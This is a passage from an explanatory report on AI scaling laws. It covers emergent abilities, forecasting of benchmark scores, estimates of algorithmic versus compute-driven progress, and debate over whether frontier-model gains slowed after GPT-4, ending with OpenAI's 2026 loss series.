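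### Replies to the scoring argument

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier and judged it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer rose with size even among small models whose scores stayed near chance, as Schaeffer's argument would predict. But they could not tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise. Sudden gains also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice rather than a long chain of tokens that must all be right.

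*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gave a stronger reply by plotting ability against loss instead of size. The team trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions at different points in training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether large and early in training or small and trained on much more text. This explains why the model size at which an ability appears can change. Meta's LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute because it was trained on more text that was also better filtered.

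On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of mathematics word problems, scores stayed near chance until a model's loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The 2.2 figure applies only to this team's text and tokens, but it is striking that tasks in two languages and with different answer formats shared a threshold.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam sets with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to all the options, did improve earlier, but they pointed out that this need not mean the models were getting better at the task. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100% has an average Brier score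 of 1.5. If it instead gives each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although it has learned nothing about the answers. This weakens one of Schaeffer's results, because he and his colleagues had used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under a smoother measure. Du and colleagues did not run the same check on the word problems, although the scoring argument fits longer answers like theirs best.

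Both accounts can be right, but about different tasks. Exact-match scoring explains much of the jump in arithmetic. The exam results, however, suggest that some abilities do not improve on any informative measure until a model predicts text well enough.

The link between loss and ability also depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their losses are equal, even if they differ in size, design or how they split text into tokens. The loss does not show in advance what those abilities will be. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), however, cites a 2023 study in which models with nearly identical losses differed substantially in performance. Loss is therefore a poor way to compare the abilities of models from different companies, which train on different text.

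### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a smooth improvement in prediction turns into an erratic test score. They followed individual questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks through each step of the scoring, using five model families. The scoring starts with the probability that the model gives to the right answer out of everything it could write, then compares it with the probabilities of the wrong options, and finally records whether the right answer was the most probable option.

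On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the first quantity rose reliably with compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Comparing it with the wrong options lowered that share to 40%, and scoring each question as right or wrong lowered it further.

For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong answer 5%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The loss on the right answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61, a large improvement, but the model's choice changes from right to wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher must also predict the probabilities of the wrong options, which a law for average loss does not provide. The Brier score can remove a sudden jump, but it is still hard to forecast because it depends on those probabilities too.

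### Forecasts of GPT-4 and of other models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt to predict a large model's performance from smaller models. Soon after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code.

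OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models trained with up to a thousandth of its compute. It used the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem, and fitted the formula

average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k),

where C is compute, and α and k are positive constants. This measure registers progress from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred, which an ordinary test would probably miss. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished, so it could not adjust them to the result.

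OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the forecast and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the chart for only one group, the third easiest, and reported that the predictions for the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. The formula also needs problems that even the small models solve occasionally, so it can predict that a weak ability will become strong but is little help in predicting an ability that the small models never show. Since OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, outsiders could not repeat the forecast.

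The same report includes a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. The task, Hindsight Neglect, is to judge whether a bet was worth taking when a good bet has happened to lose or a bad one to win. Accuracy fell as earlier OpenAI models grew but rose with GPT-4, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. Such reversals are evidence against treating a decline as a permanent limit of scaling, but they don't show which declines will reverse.

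Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, measured how common irregular trends are. They re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) had scores that followed a simple, predictable curve as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, varied too much to fit a curve, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. Some of these 28 tasks did improve with scale, suddenly or unevenly, but a simple curve could not predict their scores from the loss.

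Small changes to an experiment could also alter the result. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages that OpenAI had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, one collection of training text appeared better than another when the team measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one project but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer options. Some of the irregularity probably came from the measurements. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was clearer in the project with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues relied on existing data from two projects and allowed that better techniques might make forecasts more dependable, so the 39% figure describes the practice of the time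 rather than a permanent limit.

A forecast's accuracy also depends on how far it extrapolates in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted a model's pass rates from the results of models trained with less compute. For the model and benchmark in that test, the forecasts were useful if the other models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The errors grew when the forecasts used only models with less compute than that. OpenAI's forecast across a factor of a thousand in compute was therefore ambitious, though leaving out the hardest problems probably made it easier.

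### Predicting benchmark scores in 2026

The usual method has two steps, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes. A researcher first predicts the loss L from the compute, and then converts it into a score with an S-shaped curve:

score ≈ a × σ(b × (L − l₀)) + c.

Here σ is a function that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, l₀ is the loss at the centre of the steep part, and a, b and c are constants fitted to one benchmark. If all the small models score near zero, they lie on the flat end, where many different curves fit them equally well, and the data don't show where the steep part begins.

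*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a neural network trained on the records of many openly available models. The network uses a model's scores so far and its losses on individual tokens to predict its later scores. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. However, the method needs scores from earlier in the same training run, so it is less useful for deciding whether to start one.

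The most promising work deals directly with the flat end. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues made tests easier by giving models part of a worked solution. They showed either the first part of the solution or all of it with some words hidden, and varied the amount. Small models that had scored near zero began to answer correctly, and their accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one family of models stayed near zero without hints until 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model above 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored more than 7%.

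Van Adrichem and colleagues found that more help raised scores in much the same way as more scale. They therefore fitted one curve to both:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)),

where C is the logarithm of the compute or the number of parameters, H is the amount of help, F is the score from guessing or noise, and the other letters are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. Across GSM8K and two much harder benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 percentage points with an ordinary curve to 4.3 with hints. The ordinary curve failed badly in one case. Fitted to the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family, it predicted almost 100% for the largest on a set of competition mathematics problems. The true score was 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

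In another version, a stronger model that can see the solution influences each token the tested model writes. This method used models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times as much compute. The prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same models missed by 13. Scores rose smoothly with hints, which suggests that models can improve gradually while still scoring zero, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023.

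These were tests on models that already existed, not predictions registered before training. They covered five model families, only one of which was built as a series for studying scale. The accuracy of the stronger-model version also depended on averaging several training runs at each level of compute. With one run at each level, its average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. All the versions require problems with known, readable solutions, so they would be hard to apply to unanswered research questions. The ability to answer such questions is among the abilities people most want to forecast.

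### Overall ability and particular abilities

Forecasts improve when researchers average many tests. The 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues cites a claim that individual tasks could be hard to predict, but the combined result of dozens of benchmarks followed a clearer trend. The claim came from the team whose 46 tasks Lourie and colleagues later re-examined. The GPT-3 series had shown the same contrast, with a steady rise in the average over 42 benchmarks and a steep jump in arithmetic.

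Part of the reason is that errors on individual tasks partly cancel in an average. If the forecast for each of 46 tasks is typically wrong by 10 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast for their average is typically wrong by only 10/√46, or about 1.5 points. The errors cancel less when several tasks depend on the same missing skill. Du and colleagues' four tasks all began to improve at the same loss, so they would have pushed an average in the same direction.

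Overall ability is more predictable than any particular ability, provided the developer keeps to similar data and methods. This supports expecting the next larger model to be better on the whole, but it gives much less support for predicting that the model will have a specific skill or lack a dangerous one. Ord's million-fold figure also doesn't show whether the improvement will be worth the money, because buyers pay for particular abilities, and the same small fall in loss may bring several of them or none.

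## How much progress came from compute and how much from better methods

Whether AI will keep improving depends partly on where its past gains came from. If most came from more compute, progress should slow when developers can no longer increase compute so quickly, but it may not slow if most came from better methods. GLIDE beat DALL-E with about the same training compute, which shows that a new method can matter a great deal, but one comparison can't show how much methods contributed across the field.

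Researchers measure both contributions in the same unit by asking how much compute a better method saves. A method that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute has tripled the "effective compute":

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods triple efficiency each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. That is 3.9 doublings, 2.3 from compute and 1.6 from methods. If compute growth then falls to twofold a year, the total falls to 2.6 doublings, a slowdown of about a third. If methods had been raising efficiency tenfold a year, the same change would slow progress by less than a quarter. Both calculations assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate when compute grew more slowly, which some researchers now dispute.

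### The growth of training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems, the oldest from 1952. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. In the deep-learning era, from 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every six months.

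From late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, large companies also trained some models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. The compute for these models grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues had only 16 such models to fit, so they said the slower growth might be noise and were not confident that the large models formed a separate trend. Earlier estimates of the doubling time had ranged from 3.4 months to two years or more, because each relied on few models and assumed a single trend.

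Training compute for leading language models has grown slightly faster than the deep-learning average. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth at fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, so the growth came mostly from higher spending and less from cheaper computation. It can therefore continue only if developers keep finding the money, chips and power.

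### Estimating the contribution of methods

The standard estimate of the contribution of better methods comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three old tests of text prediction, including the Penn Treebank test that OpenAI used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. For about 231 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023, they had the perplexity, date, number of parameters and amount of training text that they needed for the estimate.

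They then took the Chinchilla formula for loss and added time to it:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The two new factors shrink the penalties for limited parameters (N) and limited text (D) over time, even if N and D stay the same. A model from a later year therefore performs as if it were larger or had been trained on more text. In most versions, the team set the floor, E, to zero because they didn't have enough data to estimate it precisely.

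The fitted constants show how long better methods take to double the effective number of parameters, T(N) = (α/a) ln 2, and the effective amount of text, T(D) = (β/b) ln 2. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two rates add:

1/T(compute) = 1/T(N) + 1/T(D).

For example, if effective text doubled every 12 months and effective parameters every 24, effective compute would double every eight. The team also found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved roughly every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

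The uncertainty around this figure grew between the preprint and conference versions of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, from a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months to a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. The team had tried around 90 variants of the formula, and the summaries of the two versions use them differently.

| Version | Formulas used | Halving time (median) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
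| Preprint, summary figure | the preferred one | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months |
| Preprint, robustness check | the ten best, pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months |
| Conference paper, main estimate | the preferred one | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months |
| Conference paper, summary figure | all the main forms, pooled | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months |

The preprint's narrow interval covers only the uncertainty within one formula. The conference paper's interval also covers disagreement between formulas, and when the preprint pooled results across formulas as a check, its interval was nearly as wide. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which reasonable formula a researcher picks. A halving time of 22 months is a 1.5-fold gain a year, while one of two months is a 64-fold gain. Ho and colleagues were sceptical of the fast end of this range.

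Growth in compute contributed more than better methods did. If methods doubled efficiency every eight months from 2014 to 2023, they improved it about 22,000-fold, while training compute grew about a million-fold. That is 14 doublings from methods and 20 from compute, so compute supplied nearly 60% of the doublings.

Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement between pairs of models using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. For the step from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3, they credited 63% to more parameters, 30% to more text and 7% to better use of the text. This fits the finding that GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 mainly in size. For the longer step from a 2012 network to GPT-3, they credited 24% to methods. They offered these percentages only as illustrations, but concluded more generally that compute accounted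 for 60% to 95% of the gains.

The method has several weaknesses. No model in the dataset matched an older one with 22,000 times less compute, or even 10,000 times less. Developers tended to adopt new methods and larger budgets together, so the effects of each are hard to separate, and the formula can't distinguish better algorithms from better text. It also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at a given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in which Anson Ho reviews the evidence, including his own, cites the researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could bias the result in either direction. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, and Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

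### Improvements that pay off at large scale

A deeper problem is that the value of a method can depend on how much compute a developer uses with it. Suppose reducible loss falls as C^(−0.04) with an old method and as C^(−0.05) with a new one, where C is compute. The two methods perform equally at one unit of compute. To match the new method at C units, the old one needs C^(0.05/0.04), or C^1.25, units.

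| Compute with the new method | Reducible loss | Compute the old method needs | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | none |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 100,000 | 10 times |
| 100 million | 0.40 | 10 billion | 100 times |

If a developer adopts the new method at 10,000 units of compute and later trains with 100 million, the method's advantage over the old one grows from 10-fold to 100-fold. On a chart this looks like steady progress in methods, but nobody invented anything in the meantime, and the advantage would have stayed at 10-fold if compute had not grown.

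*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that much of the measured progress is of this kind. The researchers first removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, together reduced it 7.9-fold, far less than the 21.7-fold they would have expected from multiplying the separate gains.

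They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer's lead grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one, and they extrapolated it to about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. By contrast, a modern transformer and one stripped of most improvements made since 2017 had scaling curves with almost the same slope. Switching from Kaplan's recipe for balancing parameters and text to Chinchilla's also brings a gain that grows with scale, because the recipes lead to increasingly different models as budgets rise.

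At the compute budgets of 2023, their reconstruction gives

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's balance) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360.

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain, measured in doublings. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the decade might be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have brought.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large "mixture of experts" models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Their efficiency rises about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary transformer, so against that baseline the rate of progress is zero. Both figures are correct, but neither shows how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing.

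The 3,360-fold figure is uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the team extended the lines about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in a slope would change the result greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Whatever the exact figure, if two methods have different slopes, the gain from switching depends on compute as well as on the methods, and no single multiplier describes it.

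Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* draws the same distinction between layer normalization, which speeds up training in both small and large networks, and multi-query attention, which saves memory and so helps little until models are large. Improvements that mainly help large models are also hard to discover without a lot of compute, since a small trial may show no benefit.

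This weakens the case that better methods would sustain progress if growth in compute slowed. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute could also slow algorithmic progress substantially. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, however, treats the finding as only weak evidence that past rates of algorithmic progress are a bad guide to the future.

### How companies may measure their own progress

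Tom Davidson accepts that improvements depend on scale but doubts that this distorts the companies' own figures much. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), he considers whether AI systems that automate AI research could improve rapidly with a nearly fixed amount of computing hardware. Estimates that include gains from growing compute would make such rapid improvement look more likely than it is.

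The size of the error depends on the comparison. Davidson guesses that a company measures its progress against its own recent methods, and he illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its scaling curve for the 2025 methods shows that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so it records a gain of

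10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3.

To measure the gain from the new methods without extra compute, the company should instead test them at the 2025 scale. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the resulting smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. In this example, about a quarter of the measured progress, counted in doublings, depended on the increase in compute.

The distortion is much smaller than in a comparison with LSTMs because the old and new models are both transformers, so the transformer's growing advantage helps both and mostly cancels out. If companies compare their methods every few months, compute has even less time to grow between measurements, and Davidson concludes that the correction is probably small.

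He explains why the long historical record may be a poor guide to what companies report internally, but he doesn't show that they measure progress this way. He bases his guess partly on rumours of tenfold gains a year, and he calls on companies to publish the figures needed to check it.

### Why the estimates range so widely

Part of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of seven published model recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The earliest were GPT-2's recipe and a collection much like GPT-2's training text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from GPT-2's recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

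Replacing both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. These results are based on ten fairly easy benchmarks, so other tests might favour different data. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which can learn from messier text. They think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, by preventing numerical failures and saving memory. An efficiency multiplier does not measure this benefit, since the extra compute might have been unusable without those designs.

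Other recent estimates are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had not been given the same tests. Their main estimate was a sixfold gain a year, but two other approaches gave 10-fold and 20-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated a 16-fold to 60-fold gain a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

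| Source | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | public recipes and text, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | selected pretraining methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | none for the yearly rate |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | pretraining, text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | mostly pretraining, benchmark scores | 6× | 2–50× |
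| MIRI | catch-up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× |

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. The lower ones cover pretraining, while MIRI's includes post-training, which has recently brought large gains. Developers can also raise benchmark scores by training on similar questions, while loss on old texts leaves less room for such tuning.

MIRI's figure measures catching up, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of ability falls. A developer who is catching up can train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it learned from and took about 3% of the compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation therefore lets developers reach existing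 abilities with less compute, but it doesn't by itself give the leading developer a more capable model.

Small samples add to the spread, because chance differences between models can skew any trend fitted to a handful of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Based on these two models alone, efficiency improved fivefold in a month, which extrapolates to an implausible 5¹² (about 240 million) times in a year.

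In Epoch AI's review, Ho's best guess is that methods improve about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. He also notes a recent year in which abilities improved without much growth in training compute, and suspects that better data was the reason. This is some evidence that methods can advance without a matching increase in compute. But the range of estimates is so wide that methods could have contributed much less than compute or more than it.

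### Small models that beat larger ones

Sara Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* uses examples instead of fitted curves to argue for the importance of better methods. Meta's Llama 3, with only 8 billion parameters, overtook Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion, within about a year. Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model from the group Hooker then led at Cohere, outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM of 2022.

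The strongest version of her argument is that better data, training methods and post-training keep letting small models do what recently required huge ones. A developer who spends everything on size may therefore gain an advantage that soon disappears.

The usual reply is that fewer parameters need not mean less compute. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as GPT-3 saw. The usual rule gives

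6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

more than twice GPT-3's training compute. The published Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.95 for a model of this size with this much text, slightly better than its 2.00 for GPT-3, with no improvement in method at all. The later refit puts the two about level. Patel and Han report that leading models now train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla balance recommends.

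The reply works for comparisons with GPT-3 and BLOOM, but not for Falcon. Its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the compute of the Llama model that outperformed it. Under both versions of the Chinchilla formula, Falcon should have the lower loss, so better data or methods must explain Llama's lead. Epoch AI gives another example that supports Hooker's argument. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of roughly two- to fivefold a year.

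Hooker is therefore right that the compute needed for a given ability falls quickly. But her examples compare new small models with old large ones. They would show that scale no longer helps only if the small models matched large ones built at the same time with equally good data and methods.

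## Whether gains slowed in frontier models after GPT-4

A fair test of scale compares a very large model with smaller ones released at about the same time. OpenAI seemed to provide such a test in February 2025, when it released GPT-4.5, which was larger than its other recent models, and many people concluded that scaling had failed. The press had led them to expect this by reporting the previous autumn that larger pretraining runs were no longer producing worthwhile gains.

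### The reports of late 2024

Headlines that autumn declared scaling dead. According to Transformer's summary, they claimed that companies were no longer gaining enough from larger pretraining runs to keep scaling them up at the same pace. Outsiders could do little to check this because the companies did not publish the losses of their successive models.

Ilya Sutskever, who had told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, spoke about pretraining again in December at NeurIPS, the largest academic conference on machine learning. A few days later, in the podcast *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, the policy writer Dean Ball said Sutskever had told the conference that the era of pretraining was ending because developers had run out of internet text. Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, replied that Sutskever had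 said pretraining "as we know it" was ending. Lambert took this to mean the end of the period when developers could scale quickly on internet text.

If gains slowed because developers were running out of new text, the scaling laws could still hold, since the Chinchilla formula already predicts small gains from enlarging a model without training it on more text. The laws would have failed if loss had stopped falling while developers still had plenty of new text.

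### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as "a big disaster". He was describing OpenAI's private opinion from outside the company, but his account matches the public reaction.

GPT-4.5 did better on broader tests than its reputation suggests. Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 points to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. In the table, "reasoning" marks models trained to work through a problem at length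 before answering.

| Model | Released | Reasoning | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version ("3.6") | October 2024 | no | 134.3 | 129.9–138.7 |
| GPT-4o, third version | November 2024 | no | 129.4 | 125.0–131.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
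| o3 | April 2025 | yes | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | yes | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | yes | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | yes | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

GPT-4.5 scored 8 points above the latest GPT-4o, a record for models that do not reason. But OpenAI's o1, released two months earlier, scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5. Post-training had already improved o1 beyond what a larger base model could achieve by itself, so GPT-4.5 disappointed people who compared it with o1, although it clearly improved on GPT-4.

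Earlier GPT models had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as their predecessors, according to Transformer, and another step of that size would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP to pretrain GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 instead used less compute than GPT-4.5. The reception was cool again. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* called the model "uneventful" because its author had drafted a list of observations about AI shortly before the launch and found nothing that needed revising.

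GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 on the ECI, a bigger gap than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose versions scored between 113 and 118. But it scored only 3 points above o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, so people who had followed each release saw a small improvement. Some of those who tried GPT-5 in ChatGPT may also have seen less than it could do, because the system chose automatically when to reason and, as Second Thoughts noted, many users reported that it often chose wrongly.

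Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 a month before GPT-5. Transformer reports that xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model to date, yet reviewers did not judge it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Its ECI of 146.9 is above Claude Opus 4's 143.0 and below GPT-5's. This looked like further evidence against scale, but Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force" a result while its rivals worked on better algorithms. If he is right, Grok 4 is evidence of the value of good methods more than of the limits of size.

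### Two explanations

Sceptics took these releases as proof that scaling had failed. The models with the most pretraining were not the best, and OpenAI, which had done more than any other company to popularise scaling, had chosen to do less pretraining.

The other explanation is that larger pretraining runs still worked but were a poor use of scarce chips in 2025. By You's estimate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of that year, and the company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Training models to reason was bringing comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and would become attractive again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

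The two accounts agree about what happened in 2025, and that another huge pretraining run would have been a bad investment that year. They differ on what would happen when developers returned to pretraining with more chips and better methods. The loss of new base models should have started falling again if companies had only postponed scaling, but stayed about where it was if scaling had failed. Nobody outside the companies could check, because the companies published benchmark scores for finished products, which combine the effects of pretraining and post-training.

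### OpenAI's loss series

OpenAI published the missing measurements on 22 November 2026, in Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A chart at the top of the post shows the loss of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward. Pachocki wanted to persuade developers to adopt common limits tied to such measurements.

OpenAI measures how well each base model predicts the company's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test as a fixed snapshot of that code, which OpenAI holds out of training. The test resembles the one OpenAI used in 2023 to forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller models. Microsoft, which has access to OpenAI's test set, then added a result for one of its own base models.

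| Base model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | none (not an OpenAI model) |
| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | new results on open mathematics problems |

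The third column is e raised to minus the loss, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens. Loss also measures compression, which is why Pachocki calls a base model a compressor. A program can use a model's predictions to store text in about −log₂ p bits per token, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. Dividing the loss by ln 2 converts it to bits, so storing OpenAI's code would take about 1.31 bits per token with GPT-4 and about 1.10 with the model with a loss of 0.76. Weights & Biases recounts that the GPT-4.5 team preferred loss to benchmarks as a measure of progress and believed that small improvements in loss could change a model's behaviour disproportionately.

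On the chart, loss hardly changes between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, observed that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a lower loss that OpenAI's main models did not match until GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Loss began to fall with GPT-5.3 in early 2026 and kept falling through GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An unreleased internal model has an even lower loss.

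The series cannot be combined with the comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Pachocki explains that, because of the text those two models were trained on, how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities. If GPT-2 had a high loss on company code, that would mostly show that it had seen little code. Pachocki thinks comparing the two with modern models on general text would still be informative, but he published no such figures.

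In a footnote, he attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. He writes that automation by AI systems accounts for a smaller part, although AI had already made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. He does not say how much of the fall came from research and how much from compute.

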